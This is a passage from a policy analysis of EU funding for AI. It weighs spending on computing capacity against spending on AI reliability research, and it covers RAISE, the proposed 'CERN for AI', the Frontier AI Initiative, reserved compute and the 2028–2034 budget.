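Reliability matters most in the uses where the EU says it wants to lead. The Gigafactories are supposed to focus on complex industrial and mission-critical applications, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). A railway that uses AI to detect obstacles can't tolerate many missed ones, whereas a marketing department can tolerate a model that sometimes invents a fact, because someone will read the text before publishing it. The claim that unreliability blocks adoption is therefore most plausible for transport, health care and heavy industry,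 and least plausible for office work.

Even where AI is reliable, some computing centres may struggle to find customers. Open Future points out that Europe has too few AI laboratories large enough to keep a Gigafactory busy, so operators will have to attract many smaller users. Reliability research could help bring in hospitals and manufacturers, but it wouldn't create a European company that trains models on OpenAI's scale.

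### Checking models that Europe doesn't make

Europe's dependence on foreign AI is an argument for reliability research as well as for computing centres. According to Mousavizadeh, the providers of large language models are American, apart from France's Mistral. European schools, banks and ministries that use the American models need a way to find out how they fail, and the companies that sell the models have a commercial interest in the findings.

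The AI Office can now demand access to these models, and anyone can test those that are publicly available. But the tests that the office's outside experts develop will stay private, so a hospital can't use them to choose between two products.

Checking models also costs much less than building a rival. Draghi estimates that training a single leading model could cost $10 billion by 2030. The AI Office's safety unit and testing contract together cost about €7 million a year, and even ten times that amount would be less than 1% of the cost of training that model.

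Capacity and reliability research aren't substitutes, however. A good test can show a ministry that an American model gives bad legal advice, but it doesn't provide another model to use. If an American company withdrew its model from Europe, the test would be worthless and a European computing centre might be very valuable. Europe's dependence on American models is therefore a reason to fund both. It also makes a small increase in reliability funding look like good value, because so little is spent on it now.

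### Why large totals are attractive

Politics probably explains part of the imbalance, because a €30 million research programme could produce excellent science but would make a less impressive announcement than spending on capacity. Haeck (2026) reported in *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* that the July 2026 call fulfilled a promise von der Leyen had made at the Paris summit. In Paris she had described the €10 billion for AI Factories as the largest public investment for AI in the world. Pascarella reported that she said in September 2025 that the Commission had hoped to mobilise €20 billion for the Gigafactories and had received proposals worth €230 billion.

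The Commission's way of counting makes the difference larger. The InvestAI total combines €50 billion of public money with €150 billion from investors, so the announced sum is four times the public contribution. Private investors may join a computing centre because they expect to sell its services, but few will fund research whose results anyone can use for free. A public euro for reliability research therefore usually adds only one euro to an announced total, even if it does more good.

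The fear of falling behind is also an old way to win support for technology spending. In *Situating the Current Political Moment*, the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, compares today's debate with worries about Japan and the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, which led to similar calls for investment in high technology. The fear may be justified this time, but it favours projects that look like a way to catch up, and a big computing centre looks more like one than a new reliability test does.

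The Commission can't simply add money for either purpose. Warso explains that it has to work within the seven-year budget, so under pressure to act it repackages funds from existing programmes. She thinks the choice of what to repackage shows that the Commission now sees AI mainly as something to sell and use, and less as something to study. National governments have little room for extra spending either. Draghi warned in 2025 that public debt would reach 93% of GDP within a decade.

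The budget rules are a weaker excuse for neglecting reliability research than for failing to find billions of euros in new money. Existing money can be reallocated in small sums as well as large ones. An extra €32 million a year is about a tenth of what the two research calls of January 2026 offered, and the Commission could find it by changing a few topics in the next work programme.

Investors, who tied their €150 billion pledge to simpler AI rules, have also influenced the priorities. Warso cites the researcher Leevi Saari, who calls this an "inversion of conditionality", in which investors set conditions for their cooperation instead of the state setting conditions for its money. The state could have asked for commitments on reliability in the same negotiations, such as access to the companies' models for independent researchers.

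Outsiders can't easily tell how much such pressures mattered compared with the economic arguments. Parliament and the Council debate a law partly in public and leave a record of amendments and votes. Warso points out that much less is public about how the Commission chose Gigafactories and arrived at a budget of roughly €20 billion for them.

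## RAISE and the proposal for a "CERN for AI"

The Commission could also fund reliability research through its own institute. In 2024 von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, does (Juijn, Pataki et al., *CERN for AI*, 2024). In November 2025 the Commission launched a much smaller body, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), with €107 million for a pilot. *CERN for AI*, written for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), had proposed an institute with €30–35 billion over three years. RAISE will probably spend only a few million euros on reliability research. CFG's institute would spend far more on it, but also far more on computing power.

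### What RAISE pays for

RAISE first appeared in the AI Continent Action Plan, which the Commission published in 2025. In a response to a consultation on the plan's research side, the Centre for Future Generations described two parts. "AI in science" helps researchers in other fields use AI, for example to search for new materials. "Science in AI" covers research on AI itself, which would include reliability research.

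At the launch, officials talked mostly about the first part. The European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* (2025) mentions cancer treatments, environmental problems and predictions of earthquake damage. Research Commissioner Zaharieva said RAISE would develop "powerful AI models" and named health and climate among the challenges it should address, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* (2025).

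All of the €107 million comes from Horizon Europe. The programme's plans for 2026 and 2027 include a €90 million call on AI in science and a €17 million topic for a network of AI laboratories, which add up to that sum. If these two make up the whole pilot, 84% of its money is for using AI in other sciences and 16% is for research on AI itself. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025), a notice on an EU website for researchers, gives the total as €100 million and divides it among five topics.

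Reliability research will get about €4 million, or 4% of the pilot, if it receives a quarter of the network's money, the same guess as for the other mixed topics. It is unclear which projects have won money from either call.

RAISE also has €600 million from Horizon Europe for access to the Gigafactories, according to CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research*. That is nearly six times the pilot's research budget. It may overlap with the €1.7 billion that Horizon Europe contributes to EuroHPC. Researchers will have to wait for this computing time because EuroHPC hasn't yet chosen who will build the sites. CFG had suggested that teams start on the smaller AI Factories and on rented cloud computers.

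Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025) reported worries about the plan's scale, speed and flexibility. Over two years, the pilot's budget is about €54 million a year for all its subjects, less than the UK's AI Security Institute gets. Pilots are usually small, though, and the Commission could expand RAISE under the next long-term budget.

CFG had wanted RAISE to be bigger and independent of the Commission, with researchers working together in a central hub. It also hoped that RAISE would become the main user of the public share of Gigafactory computing time. Under its proposal, RAISE would at first have spent heavily on making AI trustworthy, then moved towards applications as researchers solved that problem. The Commission instead launched what it calls a "virtual institute", which suggests a network without a central laboratory.

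### The design of CFG's institute

Juijn and colleagues wanted an institute whose computing power would match that of the leading private companies by 2026. They estimated the cost over three years as follows.

| Item | € billion | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 13 | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units at €65,000 each |
| Connections between chips | 5 | Extra 28% within racks and 15% between them |
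| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 6.5 | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
| Staff | 4.5 | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
| Electricity | 1.5 | 7 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operating costs | 1 | Maintenance and administration |
| Total | 31.5 | |

The first three items make up 78% of the total. The estimate is rough. Its own assumptions give about €0.9 billion for electricity and €5.6 billion for connections, which differ from the listed amounts, but the two differences cancel out. The Centre for Future Generations' online summary, *CERN for AI*, puts the budget at €35 billion.

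The machines would be on one to five campuses, because chips that train a model together have to exchange data very quickly. Each GB200 contains two AI chips, so the institute would have 400,000 chips. The seven Gigafactories together would have the computing power of 600,000 of the older H100 chips, so CFG's institute might well be more powerful than all seven.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* (2025) describes an institute whose core mission would be to develop the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI. Its foundational programmes would study why models behave as they do and how to make them more reliable. One team might work on interpretability, while another tried to design a model whose outputs provably stay within set limits. Scaling programmes would build large models with the most promising methods. The institute would also develop hardware and applications,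 such as software for managing a power grid.

Many programmes would follow the model of ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. A programme director would have five to seven years and wide freedom to award grants, set challenges and choose partners in universities and companies. A candidate would first spend three months refining a plan and then defend it to the institute's leaders and independent experts. The plan would need a strategy, an estimate of resources and measures of success. Outside reviewers would check progress at agreed milestones.

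Other programmes would employ their own teams, often in secure buildings. This arrangement suits research that could be misused and work that needs years of close collaboration, such as training a large model. A tool that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair them or help an attacker break in, so the institute would not want to develop it through grants to a dozen universities.

Member governments would control the institute through a board, and companies could only advise. Only full members could vote or see the most sensitive research, and they would pay more than partial members. CFG wants the UK, Switzerland and Canada among the founders, partly for their researchers and money. But a Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the planned "CERN for AI" was normally for EU countries.

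Most research, probably including interpretability, would be open so other laboratories could use the results. The institute would publish its first models for anyone to download. If later models became too dangerous to publish, it would license them to vetted companies. It would keep the most dangerous ones on its own computers and let customers send them requests.

### How much would go to reliability research

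CFG wants the institute to reserve at least 25% of its spending on computing and staff for foundational programmes. CFG expects that money would otherwise shift towards quick results and immediate applications.

A quarter of the €31.5 billion would be about €2.6 billion a year, about 80 times the €32 million a year that the EU might now spend on reliability research and assurance. The other three quarters would be €7.9 billion a year, about ten times the estimate for the EU's capacity spending. The proposal would therefore increase spending on both rather than move money from capacity to reliability, and most of the new money would go to capacity. The comparison overstates both increases somewhat, because the institute's budget would include national and private money, which the EU estimates leave out.

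Most of the reserved quarter would pay for computing. If all machines count as capacity, as in the estimate for EuroHPC, only the pay of the foundational staff remains, about €375 million a year for 750 people. That is still about 12 times the EU's current spending, but only 3.6% of the institute's budget, close to the EU's estimated 4%. This count is a little unfair to CFG, because the institute would buy some machines specifically for reliability research.

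The 25% is also a minimum, and the programmes that build trustworthy models would probably do some reliability research too. But the foundational programmes include work on better reasoning, which would make models more capable as well as more reliable.

### What the Commission has called a CERN

Von der Leyen used the comparison again in February 2025, when she announced InvestAI. She said that CERN let the best minds in the world work together and that she wanted the Gigafactories to do the same, according to Science|Business (2025). The comparison fits in one respect, because both give many research groups access to machines that none of them could afford alone. But CERN is a public laboratory, whereas private consortia will own the Gigafactories and sell most of the computing time.

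Pataki, who co-wrote CFG's reports, told Science|Business that the Gigafactories were the right way to create a CERN for AI, because researchers would need a lot of computing power to try several routes to trustworthy AI. His colleague Max Reddel called the money "very promising" but asked where the sites would be and how they would be run, according to Research Professional News' *'Cern for AI' seen as a positive step* (2025). The tender came 17 months later and reserved no computing time for the research Pataki had in mind.

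In October 2025 EURAXESS also applied the label to RAISE, which it called a virtual institute envisioned as a "CERN for AI". The AI researchers Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens objected to the label in *The European Commission is playing with words*, a viewpoint published by Science|Business. They want one European research centre with lasting public support, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026). AI professors might benefit from such a centre, but Hoos and Irgens's complaint about the label is reasonable, since the Gigafactories are data centres and RAISE is a network.

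In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki criticized earlier proposals for focusing too narrowly on the use of AI in science. The RAISE pilot has the same focus, with about 84% of its money apparently for that purpose.

### The Frontier AI Initiative

In November 2025, France, Germany and the Commission announced a plan closer to that of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). The Frontier AI Initiative would be a non-profit laboratory with public and private funding, and its founders want it to develop more capable and more reliable models. They promised to make it the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world. In this case, the comparison with CERN comes from CFG, whose paper *Frontier AI initiative* recommends CERN, with its 24 member countries and researchers of more than 100 nationalities, as an example of how to share resources.

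Thirty leading researchers had backed the laboratory by January 2026, and it was due to launch in late March (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*). It is unclear whether it launched or how much money it has. In July, the OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026) described an effort to coordinate research, infrastructure and governance, which sounds looser than a laboratory.

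The Commission has started two smaller projects. It invited developers, investors and researchers to join a forum that would map existing work on frontier AI, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to bring together experts in "frontier AI"* (2026). It also opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to fund one project that will train a frontier model, as the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) explains. The stated aims of both are mainly competitiveness and European independence.

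The competition offers little computing power for its ambitions. The model must have at least 400 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the winner can use at most 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year. Even if all 19 AI Factories had a machine as powerful as JUPITER, that share would equal only about 11,400 H100 chips, whereas the American company xAI was already using a cluster of 100,000 chips in 2024. *Comissão Europeia lança Frontier AI Grand Challenge para reforçar a liderança europeia*, a notice from Portugal's research funder FCT, nevertheless claims that the winner's access guarantees conditions comparable to those behind the world's most advanced models.

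Germany's innovation agency SPRIN-D prefers several laboratories to a central one. It coordinates Next Frontier AI, a programme to create three new laboratories through a competition planned to start in July 2026. With three laboratories, one bad choice of director would do less harm. But Juijn and colleagues blame the weakness of earlier European projects on dividing people and machines among several places.

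### Could Europe afford the institute?

CFG's proposed institute would cost about €10.5 billion a year, more than three quarters of Horizon Europe's yearly budget. Juijn and colleagues acknowledge that the EU can't take this from its existing budget. They suggest joint borrowing, as during the Covid-19 pandemic, or contributions from the Commission, member states and companies.

They also argue that a smaller investment would be riskier, because most customers choose the best models and a second-rate European one might earn almost nothing. This is reasonable for selling AI, but it applies less to reliability research. A team that discovers why language models give false answers has a useful result whether or not Europe has the best model.

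Juijn and colleagues expect that if the research failed, the institute could recover much of its money by renting out its machines. That argument looks weaker now that some potential Gigafactory bidders have begun to doubt that there will be enough customers. CFG notes that AI chips last about four years on average, so the institute would need new ones soon after its first three-year budget ran out.

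Another critic, identified by Research Professional News as Koski, thought the EU should make better use of EuroHPC instead of "reinventing the wheel". CFG replies that the AI Factories are too small for frontier models and lack a targeted research strategy. The Gigafactories would partly solve the size problem. An institute that used the public share of their computing time would need money mainly for staff and other operating costs. Juijn and colleagues estimate these costs at €5.5 billion over three years, so the institute would need roughly that amount instead of €31.5 billion.

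CFG has become more cautious about the need for scale. In *Building CERN for AI*, written soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model built with relatively few resources, it argued that the richest developer wouldn't necessarily win, but it kept the €30–35 billion budget. In its later report on AI preparedness, CFG wrote that Europe was unlikely to lead by outspending American and Chinese developers. It also listed the CERN for AI as a longer-term option, less urgent than basic research on AI safety.

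### Pay and recruitment

The estimate allows an average of €500,000 a year per employee, five times the €100,000 assumed per researcher in the estimates of EU spending. Juijn and colleagues point out that companies such as Google DeepMind have offered top researchers millions of dollars in shares. They also expect computing power to attract people who can't run large experiments at a university.

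EU pay rules would be an obstacle, so CFG recommends setting up the institute as a Joint Undertaking, which can set its own terms of employment. EuroHPC has the same legal form but chose restrictive terms, and in 2023 it had recruited only 21 additional people, for a total of 36, according to European Court of Auditors figures that CFG cites. The legal form therefore won't help unless the governments in charge approve salaries far above their own officials' pay.

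Even with high salaries, 3,000 people would be hard to find. The UK's AI Security Institute, which CFG presents as a model of fast hiring, has a little over 100 technical staff. A much larger European institute would recruit from universities and perhaps from the AI Office, which would then have fewer people to test models. ARPA-style programmes would reduce this problem because researchers could take part without leaving their employers.

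### A goal without an accelerator

A central institute for AI reliability could spend billions on the wrong idea, because researchers disagree about which approach is most likely to work. Some want to understand existing models, while others want to replace them with designs that are easier to control. Particle physicists can usually agree on what a new accelerator should measure, and they need one very large machine to do it, but AI reliability research has no equivalent machine.

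CFG's reply is to fund several ideas at once. Juijn and colleagues propose three to ten programmes on approaches that companies neglect. They argue that companies mostly copy one another, so a public institute could find something valuable by looking elsewhere. The later blueprint allows for as few as a tenth of the programmes reaching their goals, because one breakthrough could justify the cost of the failures.

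Three to ten programmes may be too few when each is unlikely to succeed. If each has a one in ten chance of success and their results are independent, the chance that all of them fail is about 73% with three programmes, 35% with ten and 4% with 30. An institute that expects most of its projects to fail would therefore be safer with many small programmes than with a few large ones, at least until some of them show results.

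A high failure rate also makes the institute difficult to judge. After five disappointing years, its board might not know whether the institute had been unlucky or badly run. The milestones in each director's plan would help if they showed what researchers had learned. For example, a team could fail to build a provably safe model but still publish a method that works for smaller models.

### Would it add to the race?

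Juijn and colleagues accuse AI companies of neglecting safety in a race to release products first. Yet they write in their blueprint that the institute should one day be able to push the limits of the most advanced AI. A well-funded European competitor might lead American and Chinese developers to move even faster.

CFG answers that the institute would be under public control and would mostly explore different methods from the big companies. Pataki told Science|Business that Europe shouldn't try "to remake ChatGPT". The institute would also decide in advance which dangerous abilities would trigger stricter security or closer monitoring of a model. CFG hopes this would encourage other developers to raise their standards.

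Other parts of the design might encourage the institute to hurry. It would have to strengthen the European economy from the first day and earn some of its money by licensing models, so it would have the same reason as a company to release a better model quickly. Its member governments could also press it to move fast, since CFG presents the institute to them partly as a last chance to catch up with the United States and China.

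If the institute's models stayed well behind the American ones, the institute would hardly affect the race, but some of its findings might not hold for stronger models. If its models caught up, its research would be more relevant, but it would become another competitor. A smaller institute could avoid much of this problem by studying other developers' models, as the UK's AI Security Institute does, although it would need the companies' consent or help from the AI Office.

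## Reserving money and computing time for reliability work

The EU could pay for more reliability work without founding an institute. It will soon buy large amounts of computing time, it already has bodies that award research grants, and its leaders have not yet agreed on the next long-term budget. Reserving computing time would be the quickest step because it needs no new law. A guaranteed share of the budget could provide more money, but it would give applicants a reason to describe ordinary AI projects as reliability research.

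### Safety research at the AI Factories

In a December 2025 article, CEPS argued that the AI Factories "must include technical work on AI safety". In the longer study behind the article, Kyosovska and Renda asked for research tracks on safety, reliability and alignment at the Gigafactories. They pointed out that a 2024 amendment to EuroHPC's regulation already requires projects to use publicly funded computing for "trustworthy and ethical" AI models. Nobody had yet turned this requirement into a research or evaluation programme.

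CEPS gives no cost for the idea. If a researcher costs €100,000 a year, ten at each of the 19 AI Factories would cost €19 million a year, about 3% of the EU's average yearly contribution to EuroHPC. Part of that contribution comes from Horizon Europe, which exists to fund research, so the Commission might not need a new budget line.

CEPS's own findings suggest that safety researchers should stay in their universities and use the Factories' machines remotely. Kyosovska and Renda compared the first 13 locations with data on patents, publications, start-up investment and job vacancies. Most of the sites were far from Europe's leading AI centres, and the regions that host them rarely worked together. A safety programme spread over 19 sites would consist of small teams, many a long way from a strong AI department. CEPS recommends remote access because it doesn't expect talented people to move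 to the machines, and the same reasoning applies to safety researchers.

The programme's scope would also need to be defined carefully. Kyosovska and Renda's idea of trustworthy AI includes neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's neurons and use less energy, and neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. Explicit rules could make a system's decisions easier to check, but using less energy doesn't make a model more reliable. If the call for proposals covered both, most of the money could go to new kinds of AI instead of reliability work.

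### A share of the public computing time

The EU and the member states could instead reserve part of the computing time they buy. CEPS doesn't suggest a percentage, so the 5% used here is only an example. Reserving 5% of the €1 billion that the EU plans to spend on the first phase of the Gigafactories would provide €50 million of computing time over five years. That is more than five times the value of the AI Office's €9.08 million testing contract, or about three times as much per year. If the member states reserved the same share of their matching contribution, the total would be €100 million.

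At an assumed price of €2 an hour for one H100 chip, €50 million would buy 25 million hours. Researchers could run about 570 chips continuously for five years, which would suit many groups running small experiments. They could also run 10,000 chips for about three and a half months, enough to retrain a fairly large model several times and see which changes made it less reliable. The second plan would be harder to arrange, because a consortium only has to make its best efforts to provide large blocks of chips.

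Reserving the time would cost no extra public money. Other public users, possibly including start-ups or hospitals with good projects, would lose one hour in 20. The consortia would lose nothing, because their revenue from public purchases is the same whoever uses the machines. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* quotes the tender's promise that these purchases will give operators "exceptional revenue predictability".

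EuroHPC and the participating states could set a quota for reliability work in their rules on who gets access. Putting the quota in EuroHPC's regulation would make it harder to drop later, but would take longer. The last amendment, which added the Gigafactories, took six months. The Commission sent it to the governments on 15 July 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), and Digital Policy Alert records its adoption on 16 January 2026.

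That amendment is a useful precedent because it protects one group of users. It contains measures for start-ups and scale-ups, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council gives go-ahead for first artificial intelligence 'gigafactories'*. It also lets the EU move unused funds to the Gigafactories. A future amendment could protect reliability researchers in the same way, or let the EU spend some unused funds on their salaries.

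Reserved computing time could easily go to waste without money for researchers' salaries. If each researcher used €100,000 of computing a year, the EU's €50 million would supply about 100 people, and paying them would cost another €10 million a year. EuroHPC could limit the waste by returning unclaimed hours to other users after a few months. It could also start by reserving time at the AI Factories, since the Gigafactories probably won't open before 2028.

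EuroHPC would need a strict rule on who qualifies, or companies could use the reserve for ordinary product testing. Requiring every user to publish its methods and results, including failures, would deter most of those companies.

### Grants through existing bodies

The CFG report on AI preparedness treats basic research on AI safety, and research on making openly released models harder to misuse, as prerequisites for many of its other recommendations. The second kind of research could also reduce the pressure to restrict such models. CFG's evaluators scored more than 40 policies against five possible futures, ranging from slow progress to AI that automates its own development, and kept the 20 that did well in all of them. The scores are the evaluators' judgements, not test results, but they are a reason to start this research before anyone knows how fast AI will improve.

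The European Research Council could fund this research immediately, without a new law, because it already accepts proposals on any subject. If an average grant is worth €2 million, 16 more grants a year for reliability would cost €32 million and double the estimated EU spending on reliability research and assurance.

The Council chooses projects for their scientific quality and doesn't reserve money for particular subjects. The European Parliament's research committee wants to protect this independence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation*. René Repasi, one of the members in charge of the legislation, argued that researchers are the best judges of which questions have long-term potential. Without a quota, the EU could only give the Council more money and hope that some of it went to reliability. If 1% did, the EU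 would have to add €3.2 billion a year to get an extra €32 million for reliability.

The European Innovation Council has more freedom to choose subjects and could invest in start-ups that build testing tools. A company that sells hospitals a way to check diagnostic software would fit its mission well, but a free public test would not. Demand for testing tools may stay weak until the AI Act's delayed duties for high-risk systems apply. Member states also want the Innovation Council to support some defence applications, according to The Brussels Times' *EU members' Horizon Europe plan reveals dual-use focus, simplified funding rules*, so testing start-ups could face more competition for its money.

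Another proposal is for member states to pay into the Alignment Project, the international research fund led by the UK. €10 million would enlarge the fund by about a third, and contributors wouldn't have to recruit reviewers or design a new programme. A national government could probably pay from its ordinary research budget. The Commission would probably have to include the payment in a Horizon Europe work programme and agree with the British government on how to audit it.

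European governments might object that their money would go to researchers outside Europe. The EU could avoid this by paying only for European proposals that the fund's reviewers rated highly but the fund couldn't afford. It would still benefit from the reviewers' expertise. The fund also concentrates on alignment, so many studies of medical or industrial AI would need other funding.

### The budget for 2028–2034

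The largest opportunity to reserve money for reliability work is the EU's next long-term budget. In July 2025 the Commission proposed about €175 billion for Horizon Europe and €234.3 billion for a new European Competitiveness Fund, of which about €54.8 billion would go to digital technology. The fund would replace 14 existing programmes and instruments, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase*.

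Some of the later proposals use current prices, which include expected inflation, and others use 2025 prices, so the table puts them all in 2025 prices. Most of the Horizon Europe figures come from Libnanews' *EU budget*, which cites a table by the Council's secretariat. The figures for the Competitiveness Fund are conversions that assume the same inflation as for Horizon Europe.

| Proposal | Horizon Europe (€ billion) | Competitiveness Fund (€ billion) |
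|---|---|---|
| Current budget, 2021–2027 | 89.3 | Did not exist |
| Commission, July 2025 | 154.9 | about 207 |
| Parliament, November 2026 | 177 | about 234 |
| António Costa, November 2026 | 140 | Unknown, but cut |

António Costa, who chairs the summits of EU leaders, proposed new cuts to the draft EU budget for 2028–2034 on 21 November 2026 to bring the governments closer together. The cuts fell mainly on the Competitiveness Fund, defence and external spending, according to The Business Times' *EU leaders' chair proposes new cuts to EU 2028-2034 budget draft* (2026). They seem to have spared research. Earlier that month, Mediafax's *UE pregătește 175 de miliarde de euro pentru cercetare și inovare* had put the governments' latest figure for Horizon Europe at €158.2 billion in current prices, or about €140 billion in 2025 prices.

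This pattern could slightly narrow the funding gap between capacity and reliability. The Competitiveness Fund would probably pay for much of AI deployment, while reliability research depends mostly on Horizon Europe, which would still grow by 57% under Costa's proposal. If reliability research kept its present share, the roughly €25 million a year it may now receive from the programme would rise to almost €40 million. But funding for capacity projects in Horizon Europe would grow at the same rate.

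### Where a reliability share could fit

A June 2026 draft gives digital technology a single sum of €43.6 billion in 2025 prices, according to the Council of the EU's *Multiannual Financial Framework (MFF) 2028-2034* (2026). The draft doesn't divide the money between computing, adoption and research, or reserve any of it for AI safety. It was a basis for negotiation and didn't bind any government.

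Parliament has been more willing to name specific purposes. Its research committee asked for a dedicated budget for critical raw materials, a section on energy infrastructure and a programme for defence research. None of the changes The Brussels Times describes concerns AI reliability. But the committee also wants compulsory minimum sums for each part of the Competitiveness Fund and its subsections, according to CaleaEuropeana.ro's *Deputații europeni propun majorarea bugetului total al Fondului european pentru competitivitate*. If the governments accept this, the law could include a minimum for reliability.

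Reserving at least 1% of the €43.6 billion in digital money for reliability work would provide €436 million, or about €62 million a year. That is nearly twice the EU's estimated current spending on reliability research and assurance. Governments may resist a fixed minimum because they want room to respond to crises. Their June draft would let a programme's total differ from the planned amount by up to 20%, but even after a 20% cut, 1% would provide about €50 million a year.

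A weaker option is to list reliability among the fund's goals without attaching a sum. This would cost nothing and would not guarantee any funding, but it could help an official who wants to include a reliability topic in a yearly work programme, or a government that wants to ask for one. The position that member states agreed in June would give them a stronger role in overseeing the fund, according to The Brussels Times' *EU advances plan to consolidate funding tools, pushing clean tech, defence*.

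There is little time left to add either. On 25 November Parliament approved its negotiating positions on seven programmes, including Horizon Europe and the Competitiveness Fund, according to Mediafax's *Șapte programe de finanțare din viitorul buget al UE intră în negocieri*. The governments had already agreed on most of their positions, except on the money. Negotiators can still add a reliability minimum that neither side has asked for, but they would probably have to give up something else.

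### The talks in late 2026

All 27 governments must agree to the budget, and Parliament must consent to it. The governments' leaders negotiated for more than 12 hours on 26–27 November without agreeing even on the total, and planned to try again on 17–18 December, according to AP's *A Ukraine loan is in limbo after EU budget talks stall*. French President Emmanuel Macron said he couldn't conclude a deal after the end of the year because of France's presidential election in April. Hungary's prime minister, Péter Magyar, thought an agreement by Christmas was unlikely.

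In April, Parliament asked for about 10% more than the Commission proposed, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers seek €2 trillion seven-year budget with new revenue streams*. Costa's total is about 10% below the Commission's proposal. Siegfried Mureșan, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, called Costa's total unacceptable, while German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said it was still too high.

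A late agreement would hurt both kinds of AI spending. As in 2021, Horizon Europe could start late and spend less on AI than planned. A team studying how models change over several years might have to let its researchers go between grants.

The dispute over totals is a poor reason to leave out reliability. Costa's figure for Horizon Europe is about €2.1 billion a year lower than the Commission's, and that difference is more than 60 times what the EU may now spend on reliability research and assurance.

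### Labels that show what money is for

Checking whether a minimum share had been met would require two labels on spending, one for AI and one for its purpose, as Open Future's call for traceable spending implies. The Commission has already rejected the AI label as too costly and burdensome.

Labelling research grants should take little staff time. At two hours each, 1,000 AI grants would take one official 2,000 hours, a little more than a year of full-time work. Loans and regional funds would be harder to label, but the Commission could leave them out at first, as long as it didn't present the result as a share of all AI spending.

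The EU could try again in the next budget. In its June draft, the Council of the EU calls for one system to track spending and results across the whole budget, which could include tracking AI. In its April report, Parliament warned that simpler spending rules should not reduce transparency.

Member states also want less reporting and more lump-sum grants. With a lump sum, the EU agrees on a price for each package of work in advance and doesn't check what the team spent. The Commission would therefore not learn the real cost of a project's testing, but it would know the agreed price if the testing had its own package. Labelling packages instead of whole projects would show, for instance, that a €5 million robotics project included €600,000 for studying failures.

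### How applicants could game a fixed share

Even with labels, a fixed share might change how people describe AI projects more than how they spend the money. A company that wants a grant for a sales chatbot could add a few pages on robustness to its application. Officials would have little reason to object if counting the project as reliability work helped them reach their target.

The EU's climate spending shows how money reserved for a purpose can be overcounted. The June draft sets a target of at least 35% for climate and environmental goals, excluding defence and security, and Costa kept the percentage, according to WAM's *European Council chief proposes long-term EU budget, increasing defence funding by 232%* (2026). The target for 2014–2020 was 20% for climate alone, and the Commission reported meeting it with €216 billion of climate spending. In 2022 the European Court of Auditors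 estimated that this total was at least €72 billion too high and that the true share was about 13%. Most of the error came from farm spending.

Much of the error came from the method of counting. The Commission counted all of an item's cost if it expected the item to contribute a lot to climate goals, 40% if it expected a moderate contribution, and nothing if it expected almost none. Many farm payments received the 40% weight although they did little to reduce emissions. Because the weights depended on expected effects, a measure that achieved nothing could still count towards the target.

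The same weights would overstate reliability funding in the research calls of January 2026. The four mixed topics are worth €98 million, and counting 40% of that would give €39 million for reliability, or 20% of the AI money. The best guess is €25 million. If applicants for the other three AI topics also mentioned robustness and got the 40% weight, the reliability total would double to €78 million, even with no additional testing.

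A better definition would count individual tasks that produce evidence about when AI systems fail, or methods that others could use to detect or prevent failures. Reviewers could ask whether a task would be worth paying for even if it made the system no faster, cheaper or more capable. In the TURING project, helping engineers know when to distrust a simulation would probably qualify, but building the simulation model would not.

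Someone outside the department that awards the grants would have to check the labels. The Court of Auditors is independent, but its report on climate spending came more than a year after the budget period had ended. A small panel could work faster by reading a random sample of grants each year. Reading 50 grants at two days each would take 100 working days. If the panel rejected 30% of the money labelled as reliability in its sample, the Commission would reduce the reported total by 30% and make up any shortfall against the target the following year. Generous labelling would then not help officials meet the target.

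Finding panel members without a conflict of interest could be difficult, because the people best able to judge reliability research often apply for the same grants. Parliament's research committee has proposed a council of at least 30 independent experts to advise on Horizon Europe, according to The Brussels Times. Its members would come from science, industry and civil society, so some would have the same conflict. Reviewers from the UK's AI Security Institute or from universities outside the programme could help.

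The EU could avoid some of the checking by meeting the minimum only through calls dedicated to reliability research. Applicants would still exaggerate, but reviewers would compare a chatbot project presented as reliability research directly with specialists' proposals, and it would probably lose. However, testing within ordinary AI projects would no longer count towards the minimum, so the Commission would have to require it separately.

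Even counting the spending honestly can't guarantee good research. Officials under pressure to reach 1% might fund weak proposals in a year with few strong ones, so the rules should let them carry the money forward. They might also stop at 1% when there are many strong proposals, because the law requires no more.
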